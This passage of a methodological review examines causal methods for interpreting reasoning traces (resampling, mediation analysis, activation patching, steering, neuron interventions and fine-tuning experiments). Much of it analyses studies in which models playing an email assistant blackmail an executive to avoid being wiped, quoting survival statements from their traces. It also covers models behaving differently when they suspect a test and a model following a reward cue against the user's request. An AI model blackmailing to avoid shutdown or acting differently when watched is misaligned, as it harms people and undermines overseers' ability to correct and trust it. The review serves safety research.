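where the sum runs over the sentences x in C. This averages over the sentences in the class, weighting each by how often the model writes it at that point. It is a causal quantity, because it gives the result of making the model draw its next sentence from C. But it does not isolate doubt. The effective sentence in the geometry trace expressed doubt and also named the point that was in the wrong place.

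Sampling from a fixed prefix removes confounding by the earlier text, but the features within a sentence still vary together. Attributing an effect to one of them requires what *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) calls separability, meaning that the feature can be changed without changing the other features that affect the outcome. The paper studies texts such as politicians' biographies and warns that having a language model write them does not ensure separability, because the model has learned which features go together in real texts. Likewise, a reasoning model that writes its own expression of doubt will add whatever usually comes with doubt.

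### One hundred rollouts per sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to test which sentences matter in mathematical reasoning. They chose ten problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. The model wrote 100 new continuations from the start of each sentence. Comparing the continuations that start just before a sentence with those that start just after it shows what changes when the model can write something else in its place. Doing this for all 20 traces takes about 288,000 continuations.

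To compare two sets of answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

P(a) is the share of rollouts with answer a when the model rewrites the sentence, and Q(a) is the share when the original sentence stays.

When a model rewrites a sentence, it often says the same thing again. Bogdan and colleagues therefore converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept only the rollouts whose new sentence T was less similar to the original S than the median pair. Their measure is

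importance(S) = D( P(answer | T differs from S) ‖ P(answer | S) ).

Du and colleagues prove that comparing with all the rollouts, without such a filter, multiplies the difference in the probability of an answer by 1 − π, where π is the probability that the model writes the same sentence again. If the model repeated the sentence 40% of the time, a true difference of 14 percentage points would look like 8.4 points.

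The filter works poorly at points where the model nearly always writes the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues note that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning. If the model always writes an equivalent sentence, resampling cannot measure the original sentence's importance. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from any starting point. A step that works out part of the expression may be logically necessary, but rewriting it never changes the answer.

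### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences by function. Sentences that set out a plan or express uncertainty, including those that backtrack from earlier steps, had higher importance than sentences that calculate or recall facts. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The ranking was different when Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the trace after each sentence and asked for the answer at once, as many earlier studies did. Calculations then had the largest effect. The researchers explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already settled by an earlier plan. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal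 first, and from there it was much more likely to reach the right answer, 19. Asking for the answer right after that sentence doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not done the conversion yet.

They also measured how one sentence affects a later one by comparing how often a sentence similar to the later one appears with and without the earlier one. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. After subtracting its two totals, it wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of each of five later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points. The final answer was still wrong, so a sentence that begins with "Wait" can cause a model to check its work without leading it to the right answer.

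KL divergence has two disadvantages that Du and colleagues point out. It does not reveal whether a sentence moves the model towards an answer or away from it, and it can grow when probability merely shifts among irrelevant wrong answers. They use the difference

P(same final answer | s, x) − P(same final answer | s),

which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of x. They sampled 50 rollouts at each step of traces from small Qwen3 models, and counted a step as consequential if they could be at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

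Few steps passed this test. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 1.8% passed without its long thinking mode and about 0.5% with it. In thinking traces that ended in a right answer, expressions of uncertainty were again among the steps most often consequential. Calculations were too, although they ranked low in *Thought Anchors*. The two studies used different models and measures, so it is too early to say that calculations matter little.

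Reading a trace is a poor substitute for resampling it. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the consequential steps from the text alone, and gave each model a score combining how many of these steps it found with how often its picks were right. The best model reached about a ninth of the maximum score that noise in the labels allows. Models they trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on traces with right ones.

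### Effect, error and number of rollouts

Suppose a model blackmails in 62 of 100 rollouts with the sentence "I must survive", and in 48 of 100 where it writes something else at that point. The difference is 14 percentage points, and its standard error is

√( 0.62 · 0.38 / 100 + 0.48 · 0.52 / 100 ) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 28 points. The experiment can barely rule out zero, and it cannot tell a trivial effect from a very large one. If only 10 of the 100 replacements differed in meaning and 48% of those led to blackmail, the standard error would be about 16.5 points.

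In KL divergence, the same result is

0.48 · ln(0.48 / 0.62) + 0.52 · ln(0.52 / 0.38) ≈ 0.04 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For two outcomes near 50%, the divergence is roughly twice the square of the difference, so halving the difference divides it by four. Chance alone also produces a positive value. With 100 rollouts in each group and two outcomes, a sentence with no effect will score about 0.01 on average.

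To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

rollouts, where p is the rate of the behaviour. For 5 points near a rate of 50%, this is about 1,570 rollouts per group. With 100 per group the smallest effect that an experiment can reliably detect is about 20 points, and with the 50 that Du and colleagues used it is about 28.

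Testing every sentence in a trace also produces false positives. At the 5% level, a trace of 144 sentences with no effect would produce about seven. When Du and colleagues simulated traces in which no step mattered, testing each step separately still flagged at least one step in 14–25% of them. They instead look for lasting jumps in the probability along the whole trace, which lets them pool rollouts from many steps on either side of a possible jump. This method wrongly flagged fewer than 0.04% of the simulated traces. It assumes that the probability moves in jumps, so when they simulated a steady climb over five steps, it attributed the climb to a single step 81% of the time. They estimate that such climbs affect only a small minority of real traces.

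Because resampling takes a lot of compute, researchers have developed methods that need less. Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, runs the model repeatedly over an existing trace. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the trace's length, but the method does not sample what the model might have written instead.

### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

Resampling can also supply the text for an edit. To insert doubt at some point in a trace, the researcher samples many next sentences from the model and keeps one that expresses doubt. This edit is on-policy because the model could plausibly have written the sentence there. Handwritten sentences are usually off-policy, as are sentences from a trace with a different context, even if the same model wrote them.

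In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues compared these sources in scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage these actions: expressions of doubt, ethical concerns, possible consequences, alternatives, pauses and questions. Handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect, whereas resampled ones eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The pattern was similar whether they inserted the sentences at influential points or at random ones.

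They also looked at the text right around each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. The results for blackmail and for mathematics problems were:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
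| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the other kinds, but resampled sentences changed its plan only slightly more often. In mathematics, it ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context than a remark about strategy does. The advantage of on-policy edits may therefore be specific to decisions like the one in the blackmail scenario.

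Macar and colleagues also suggest that a model overrides off-policy text because it treats the text as "not me" or "not relevant". Napa and colleagues found earlier that models rarely recognise edits to their own traces, which is evidence against "not me", at least for exam questions. "Not relevant" seems more likely. One handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go almost anywhere. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", follows a far-fetched idea about getting the executive's passcode, so it is an objection to that plan as well as an expression of doubt.

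Comparing handwritten sentences with resampled ones varies both the source of a sentence and how well it fits the context. Macar and colleagues tried to improve the fit by having an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, but these still had less effect than resampled ones. A probable sentence can still be generic, so differences in fit could still explain the result. A fairer test would use handwritten objections as specific as the resampled ones.

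### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence may have little effect because the model makes the same point again later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single important step and leaving the rest of the trace in place often has little effect. It attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. Resampling removes the later steps too, but the model can write the idea again when it continues from the chosen sentence.

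To measure how persistent an idea is, Macar and colleagues cut the trace before the sentence expressing it, resample, and search the new text for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match is similar enough, they cut the new trace at that point and resample again. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds before nothing similar appears.

They then calculate the importance of the sentence using only rollouts where the idea stays away:

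importance++(S) = D( P(outcome | nothing similar to S from that point on) ‖ P(outcome | S) ).

### Statements about survival

The paper also applies resampling to misleading hints and résumé screening, but its best-known result concerns blackmail. In the scenario, adapted from Anthropic's research, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B, and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the sentences and sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

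Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their importance++ was about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. The categories had similar scores on the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*. Inserting extra statements about survival, whether handwritten or resampled, also had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail.

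If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, at rates near 50%, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 would correspond to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. With 100 rollouts per group, chance would produce a larger divergence, 0.01 on average, for a sentence with no effect, so the scores are best read as showing no detectable effect. Scores this low may also mean that the outcome was nearly certain at many of the points tested, so no sentence there could have changed it much.

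The result is more convincing because GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to label plans that emphasised self-preservation as statements about survival. If plans matter, this should have raised the survival category's score, but the score stayed close to zero.

### What the choice of traces leaves out

The prefixes all came from traces that ended in blackmail. The comparison at each prefix is still fair because the rollouts are new, but the prefixes are not typical of what the models write in this scenario. They exclude traces in which a model wrote about survival and then accepted the shutdown. They probably also include many points where blackmail was already likely, so a statement about survival could raise the rate only slightly. Bogdan and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their mathematics experiment by taking one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem.

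The effect per sentence is also small partly because of arithmetic. The probability of blackmail just after one sentence is the probability just before the next, so the changes along a trace add up to the total change from start to finish. Suppose a model blackmails in 60% of rollouts from the prompt alone. In a trace that ends in blackmail, the probability rises from 60% to 100%, so the changes add up to 40 percentage points. If the trace has 100 sentences, the average change is 0.4 points per sentence.

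A category of sentences can therefore have a large effect even if no single sentence in it does. Twenty statements about survival that each added one point would account for half of the 40 points. KL divergence makes such a pattern hard to see. Near a rate of 50%, a one-point change scores about 0.0002, so the twenty statements together would score 0.004, compared with about 0.08 for a single jump of 20 points. Importance++ helps because it also removes later repetitions of an idea, but earlier statements about survival stay in every rollout because they are part of the prefix.

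### Selecting rollouts by what they don't say

Another weakness of Importance++ is that it filters rollouts by whether the idea returns, which happens after the removal. Suppose removing a sentence has no effect, and the model blackmails in 60 of 100 rollouts either way. Suppose also that the idea returns in 90% of the rollouts that end in blackmail and in 50% of the others. A researcher who keeps only the rollouts without the idea is left with 6 that end in blackmail and 20 that do not, so the removal falsely appears to lower the blackmail rate from 60% to 23%.

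Macar and colleagues reduce this bias by cutting the trace where the idea returns and resampling from that point, instead of discarding the rollout immediately. But their measure still uses only the rollouts in which the removal eventually succeeded. A researcher could avoid this selection by replacing the idea whenever it appears, using a rule fixed in advance, and counting every rollout.

The bias matters most for the result about plans. A model can hardly blackmail someone without writing anything that resembles a plan to do so. Most rollouts without such text will therefore contain no blackmail, so plans would score highly on this measure even if removing any one of them made no difference. For statements about survival, the same selection would probably exaggerate the effect, since a model that never mentions survival again is presumably less likely to resist the shutdown. The measured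 effect was still close to zero, so the bias is unlikely to explain that result.

### A motive without a sentence

In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Macar and colleagues write that statements about self-preservation "are not a meaningful driver of blackmail". They have fairly good evidence that the statements themselves don't meaningfully drive blackmail in these models and this scenario, but weaker evidence about self-preservation as a motive.

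Every rollout begins with the full prompt, which contains the emails about the wipe and tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing "My primary goal is survival" from the trace leaves the prompt unchanged. The threat in the prompt can therefore cause the blackmail, as Anthropic's control versions suggest, even if restating it in the trace has no additional effect.

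Macar and colleagues also acknowledge that their null result is not definitive, because their measures examine only text and a model's internal representations may not match what it writes. They still consider the result suggestive. They argue that a model in a complicated situation often has to write down its goals to act on them, so if a goal influences its behaviour, the sentences expressing that goal should too.

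The strength of this argument depends on how much reasoning the decision requires. A model may need to write out the details of a blackmail plan, but it can notice that it is about to be wiped just by reading the emails. Resampling cannot distinguish a model with no tendency to protect itself from one whose tendency affects its behaviour independently of the trace.

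## Separating the words from the model's internal state

Resampling changes what the model writes next but leaves the prompt in place, and the prompt can affect the answer both directly and through the trace. To separate these two effects, a researcher can combine one prompt with a trace that the model wrote for a different prompt. This is a form of mediation analysis, with the trace as a possible mediator between the prompt and the answer.

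### Splitting the effect of a hint

Suppose the prompt for a multiple-choice question may include the hint "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". Let R(p, t) be how often the model answers B under prompt p when its trace comes from prompt t. Both p and t can be h, the prompt with the hint, or 0, the prompt without it. Summing over all possible traces c,

R(p, t) = Σ P(B | p, c) · P(c | t).

The total effect of the hint is R(h, h) − R(0, 0), which splits into two parts:

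R(h, h) − R(0, 0) = [ R(0, h) − R(0, 0) ] + [ R(h, h) − R(0, h) ].

The first bracket is the indirect effect, which passes through the text, because only the trace changes. The second is the direct effect, because only the prompt changes.

Suppose the model answers B 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. When the researcher moves the traces written under the hint to the prompt without it, the model answers B 50% of the time. The hint's total effect is 40 percentage points, of which 30 pass through the text and 10 do not.

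The split can depend on the order of the changes. The researcher could instead keep the traces written without the hint and add the hint to the prompt. If the model then answered B 25% of the time, the direct effect would be 5 points and the text would account for the other 35. The two results differ when the hint and the text reinforce each other, for example because a weak argument for B is more persuasive when a professor supports B. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes the total effect as the sum of a direct and an indirect effect. With an interaction, the size of each part depends on which trace the researcher holds fixed, so it is safer to report all four rates.

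This kind of experiment is rarely possible with people. A doctor cannot give a patient a drug together with the blood pressure that the patient would have had without it, so medical researchers have to estimate the outcome of such combinations under strong assumptions. A researcher studying a language model can paste the trace from one prompt under the other. The result may still be off-policy, since a trace that discusses the professor's opinion makes little sense under a prompt that never mentions a professor.

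### Traces that already contain the answer

A researcher learns very little from moving complete traces, because the model tends to repeat a trace's final answer under either prompt. If 60% of the traces written under the hint end with B, the model will answer B about 60% of the time after the move, and all 40 points will seem to pass through the text. This would happen even if the hint affected only the last sentence of the trace and not the reasoning before it.

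Partial traces are more informative. The researcher cuts the trace after its first i sentences, places them under the prompt without the hint, and lets the model continue. The rate of the hinted answer at each cut,

R(i) = P(B | prompt without hint, s₁, …, sᵢ),

shows how far the text up to that point has moved the model towards B.

Macar and colleagues ran this experiment in *Thought Branches* on questions from MMLU, with a professor's hint that favoured a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked by hand one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They truncated each trace after every sentence and sampled 100 continuations from each point,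 with no hint in the prompt.

The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the traces. When the model continued the biased text without the hint, it did not immediately backtrack. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly shifts many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. They contrast it with post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model settles on the answer before writing a justification.

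The experiment is good evidence that the text alone can carry a hint's influence, even if it never mentions the hint. The rise in R(i) is less informative because these traces, like the blackmail traces, all ended in the outcome under study. R(i) therefore had to climb towards 100%, as it would in an unhinted trace that went wrong by chance. Transplanting unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would show whether R(i) rises differently in hinted traces. The 40 traces were also hand-picked, so it is unclear how typical they are.

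A second curve, with the hint left in the prompt at every cut, would show how much direct influence the hint still has. Suppose that after ten sentences the model reaches the hinted answer 35% of the time without the hint and 65% with it. The difference of 30 percentage points would still depend on having the hint in the prompt, although some of that influence would pass through later sentences.

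Macar and colleagues also found that "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces when the prompt included a hint. The experimenters controlled the hint, so the hint probably caused the difference. But showing that fewer "Wait"s lead to more hinted answers would require changing the number of "Wait"s while holding the prompt fixed.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also used mediation analysis and found that traces that never mention a hint can carry part of its effect. They argue that leaving out the hint may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. To support this, they sampled 16 traces per question that switched to the hinted answer. For close to 90% of questions, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor in the hint in at least one trace. A 13% chance of a mention in each trace would be enough to produce that rate. When the hint was hidden in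 metadata or in a pattern of black squares, drawing more samples made little difference.

### Names on a résumé

The same approach can apply to a bias that a model almost never mentions. In their experiment on job interviews, Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a job description and a résumé and changed only the candidate's name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. They used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied and generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name.

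Researchers grouped similar sentences and resampled once from each sentence to estimate how each group changed the decision. Calling a candidate overqualified tended to lead to rejection. Groups that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to affect the decision in line with the model's overall bias, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.25).

A regression then estimated that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, averaged over the eight résumés. The mediation was statistically significant for five of them. The 77.5% figure does not come from resampling, so it has the weaknesses of any comparison of finished traces. If the name pushes the model towards rejection early on, the model will also write more sentences that justify rejection, and the regression will attribute the whole effect to those sentences. The figure is best read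 as the share of the bias that the text reflects, which may be larger than the share it causes.

### Moving internal states instead of words

Researchers with access to a network can also alter its internal state. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* treats activation patching as mediation analysis in which the mediator is a part of the network.

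*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) applies patching to reasoning traces by replacing the activations at the trace's tokens and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from matched control patches. The resulting "CoT Mediation Index" was usually high only in a narrow range of layers, and in some cases it was near zero even though the trace read plausibly. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend more on these activations than larger models without that tuning.

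Moving activations can transfer more information than moving words. When someone pastes a trace under a new prompt, the network recomputes all its activations, so only the words carry over. Activations at the trace's tokens also contain information from the original prompt. A high index therefore shows that the answer depends on what the network computed at those positions, which may include much more than the text. An index near zero in every layer is easier to interpret, because the trace can affect later tokens only through those activations.

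### Directions that overlap

Steering is another way to intervene on activations. The researcher adds a fixed list of numbers v to the activations h while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. To find v, researchers often average the activations on examples that involve some concept and subtract the average on examples that do not. The result is a direction in the space of activations. A probe uses a similar direction only to read the state, by measuring how far h extends along it.

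Steering has its own confounder, because a direction found for one concept may overlap with another. Let r be a direction of length 1 that controls refusal. Steering moves the state along r by

α (v · r).

If v also has length 1 and its cosine similarity with r is 0.3, steering away from "this is a test" with α = −10 also moves the state 3 units away from refusal. The model may then refuse less often even if its estimate of whether it is being tested has no effect on refusal. Editing a sentence can cause the same problem by changing several features at once, but a reader can at least see what else is in the sentence.

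The examples used to find a direction can create such an overlap. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) trained probes to separate passages where a model suspects a test from passages where it does not. In the QwQ-32B data, the model carried out the harmful request in 16.4% of the "aware" cases and 38.8% of the "unaware" ones, so a probe trained on these passages could partly be learning to separate refusal from compliance.

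They then edited the weights of three models along the probe's direction. The edits changed the text as intended. On one set of harmful requests, the share of QwQ-32B's traces that expressed suspicion of a test was 22.9% before the edit, 0% after an edit towards "unaware" and 54.7% after an edit towards "aware". The effect on behaviour was much less consistent. The table shows how often the models carried out harmful tasks with realistic details, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University.

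| Model | Unmodified | Towards "unaware" | Towards "aware" |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Making Qwen3 "unaware" doubled its harmful compliance, which could be a real effect of test awareness or could occur because the edited direction overlaps with refusal. In the other two models, the same kind of edit lowered compliance. Those models may comply more when they think nothing is at stake, but the direction could also include something else that encourages compliance. Abdelnabi and Salem acknowledge that traces often contain several entangled concepts. Edits of the same size in random directions would help show how much of each change comes from simply disturbing the weights.

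### Neurons for test awareness and refusal

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues at the University of Tokyo tried to measure this overlap directly in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). They worked with individual neurons, of which QwQ-32B has about 1.8 million. Each neuron has an activation, which is a single number, and a fixed direction. The neuron multiplies the two and adds the result to the network's state.

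The researchers looked for neurons that were unusually active or inactive in sentences such as "This appears to be a test", compared with the rest of the same traces. Only 3 of the 147 test sentences for QwQ-32B contained explicit refusal wording, so the search did not simply pick out sentences about refusing. They then held the selected neurons at their average activation from the other text, both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

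Holding 5,000 neurons fixed in QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3 reduced the rate of test statements to at most 1.4%, from initial rates of 12.6% to 51.8%. Holding random neurons fixed had little effect. Scores on mathematics and science questions did not fall much, so the intervention did no obvious general damage.

Refusal also fell in QwQ-32B. On SorryBench, a set of 440 potentially harmful requests, the unmodified model refused 59.7% of the time. The researchers considered three ways the intervention could lower this rate. It removes the test statements from the text, it may weaken the model's unstated awareness, and it changes what the neurons contribute to a refusal direction.

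To isolate the refusal direction, they ran a version of the intervention that leaves the component along it untouched. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, this version applies only

Δ − (r̂ · Δ) r̂.

Let A be the refusal rate without any intervention, B the rate with the full intervention, and C the rate with this restricted one. The fall due to the refusal direction is C − B. The researchers divided the rest, A − C, between runs that contained a test statement before the intervention and runs that did not:

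| Neurons held fixed | Fall in refusal | Runs with test statements | Other runs | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% | 39% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% | 39% | 57% |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% | 47% | 48% |

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the words explain only 4–10% of the fall and overlap with refusal by about half, but all three intervals for the words include zero. With 5,000 neurons, the other estimates are also very uncertain, and the interval for the refusal direction runs from 0 to 97%.

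The words account for a small share partly because they seldom appeared. Only 108 of the 1,320 unmodified runs (8%) contained a test statement, so removing the statements could not have changed the overall refusal rate much. The change within each group is more informative. Judging from the figures, with 20,000 neurons and the refusal component preserved, refusal fell by about 6 points in runs that had contained a test statement and about 5 points in the rest, so losing the statement seems to have added little to the drop.

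Even 6 points is probably an overestimate of the words' effect. The researchers note that other internal changes also affected those runs. They also selected runs that contained a test statement, and about 94% of those runs ended in refusal. Running the unmodified model again on the same questions would probably give fewer refusals. A second unmodified sample would measure that drop.

Two other comparisons also show that refusal and test statements can change almost independently. On questions where no test statement appeared with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered refusal from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for random neurons. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that can use tools, ordinary steering lowered refusal from 31.0% to 23.1%, but test statements only from 14.0% to 11.0%. Holding 10,000 neurons fixed gave a similar refusal rate, 22.3%,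 with test statements in only 1.5% of runs. Holding 1,000 fixed cut test statements sharply but left refusal close to its original level.

A further experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers kept each trace up to the end of its first test statement and applied the intervention only to the continuation. Unmodified continuations refused 95.6% of the time, and the intervention lowered this by at most 2.2 points. The small drop could mean that the test statement itself kept refusal high. However, the same change in log-odds that lowers refusal from 56.5% to 46.4% would lower a rate of 95.6% by only about 2 points. The result is therefore also compatible with the intervention acting just as strongly after a test statement as without one, and Feng, Minegishi and colleagues do not rely on it.

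The "about half" estimate for the refusal direction is also uncertain, because that direction could include some test awareness. The researchers found it by comparing the network's state on prompts that it usually refuses with its state on prompts that it usually answers, and the refused prompts may also look more like tests. Preserving the direction would then preserve part of that awareness along with refusal. The estimate also depends on how the researchers define the direction. When they used one direction for all layers instead of a separate one for each, the reported shares were 35% and 55%.

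Abdelnabi and Salem's edit also removed nearly all statements about being tested from QwQ-32B's reasoning, but the model then carried out fewer harmful tasks rather than more. The two studies used different requests and measured compliance differently, so their results do not directly conflict. Still, removing the words does not by itself determine whether the model becomes more or less compliant.

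### When the trace and the answer share features

Researchers can also look for internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after writing a trace. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this overlap indicates what causes the answer. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often describe a feature in words, such as "academic terminology".

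For each question, they recorded the active features at the point where the model gives its answer, once without a trace and once after its own trace. Three scores measured how similar the two sets were. The researchers then removed the shared features S from the model's state in the run without a trace, and measured how much the probability of its answer fell:

Δp = P(answer | state) − P(answer | state without S).

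They did this for five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The similarity scores were generally high, and removing the shared features often had a large effect. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, so Δp was not just measuring the damage from removing features in general. Yet the correlations between the similarity scores and Δp were negligible to weak, and some were negative in early layers. About 54% of cases with above-median similarity had an above-median causal effect, compared with 50% expected by chance.

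Researchers cannot use such similarity scores in place of an intervention, because the scores hardly distinguish large effects from small ones. The correlation may be weak partly because most scores are high, which leaves little variation to reveal a relationship, but the scores are still of little use for this purpose.

Δp measures the causal effect of the features, not of the trace. In the run without a trace, there are no written steps for the answer to depend on. The researchers also removed the shared features after the model had written a trace and found similarly large effects, but this again changes the model's internal state at the answer and leaves the words unchanged. Δp could be large if the model could already produce the answer from the question alone and the trace merely activated the same stored information. The study includes only questions on which the model gave the same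 answer with and without a trace, which makes such cases more likely. The researchers also found that important shared features did not always correspond to anything in the text.

### What a probe or direction is measuring

None of these designs can establish that a probe or direction captures the state it is named after. An intervention can show that changing a direction changes refusal, but the label "test awareness" comes from the examples researchers used to find the direction.

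Feng, Minegishi and colleagues used a separate probe to check whether their intervention also weakened the model's unexpressed awareness of being tested. They built the probe from texts labelled as coming from testing or deployment. On new texts, it ranked a random testing example above a random deployment example 81% of the time. Holding 30,000 selected neurons fixed lowered the probe's score on the prompts by 1.98, but holding 30,000 random neurons fixed also lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the fall could therefore come from general disturbance. The researchers state that the rest can be read as reduced awareness only if the probe measures that awareness correctly.

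Researchers at Anthropic have developed a method that describes activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In a version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer who was going to retire it, and there was no mention of a test in its reasoning. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

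The researchers acknowledge that the model's true belief is unobservable, so nobody can check such descriptions against it. The descriptions also sometimes include invented details about the text the model has read. The researchers instead tested whether signs of test awareness appeared more often when expected. The signs were more common in evaluations than in real use, and became less common when the researchers made a scenario more realistic. This is good evidence that the method detects something related to testing. But the same pattern would appear if the model represented a scenario as artificial without concluding that anyone was evaluating it.

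The method also allows interventions. In one experiment, the prompt revealed that even numbers earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering in a random direction. This supports the description, because the edit changed behaviour in the way its meaning predicts. But this direction might also carry a general sense of disapproval, which could make the model follow the user's request.

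It is especially hard to distinguish a model's representation of a topic from a belief about its own situation. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions as showing test awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. That topic alone could explain why the model represented the idea of a test, whether or not it suspected that it was being tested.

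## Training models to use a pattern more or less often

Instead of changing a trace, researchers can train one model on traces that contain a pattern and another on traces that lack it. Resampling keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed and measures

P(B | s, do(F)) − P(B | s, do(not F))

from a prefix s. If D₁ is training data with the pattern and D₀ is training data without it, a training experiment measures

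P(B | trained on D₁) − P(B | trained on D₀),

whatever the two models go on to write. The pattern need not appear in their traces at all.

Training also changes many other things. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a model trained to imitate a stronger model's medical reasoning became more accurate, but the error rate in the steps where it proposed diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) followed a model through fine-tuning. By step 20, its output on programming problems was 19 times as long as before and its correct traces contained verification phrases three times as often, but its accuracy had fallen from 37.5% to 14.8%. Later versions of the model did better and wrote shorter traces.

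### Priming with wrong traces

Many training experiments have two stages. Researchers first prime a model by training it to imitate example traces, and then apply reinforcement learning.

The most recent of these experiments, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026), primed a 1-billion-parameter model with GSM8K solutions containing planted errors. It tested 361 combinations of error type, position and share of corrupted solutions. After priming alone, average accuracy was 43.6% with correct solutions and 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60% at every level of corruption. This model therefore did not need correct examples to benefit from reinforcement learning.

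Priming with eight three-line traces that only add two numbers, all with wrong sums, led to 69.3% accuracy after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.7% for the full set of correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% without priming. The 69.3% may be partly luck, because eight traces with correct sums led to only 60.9%. Still, nearly all the sets of three-line traces did better than every set of GSM8K solutions. Those sets were also much smaller, so either the simpler traces or the shorter training could explain the advantage.

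The 35.0% probably understates what the unprimed model could do. The scoring accepted only answers in an exact format, and this model's traces were poorly formatted. Priming may have helped partly by teaching the model where to put its answer.

### Priming with checks and backtracking

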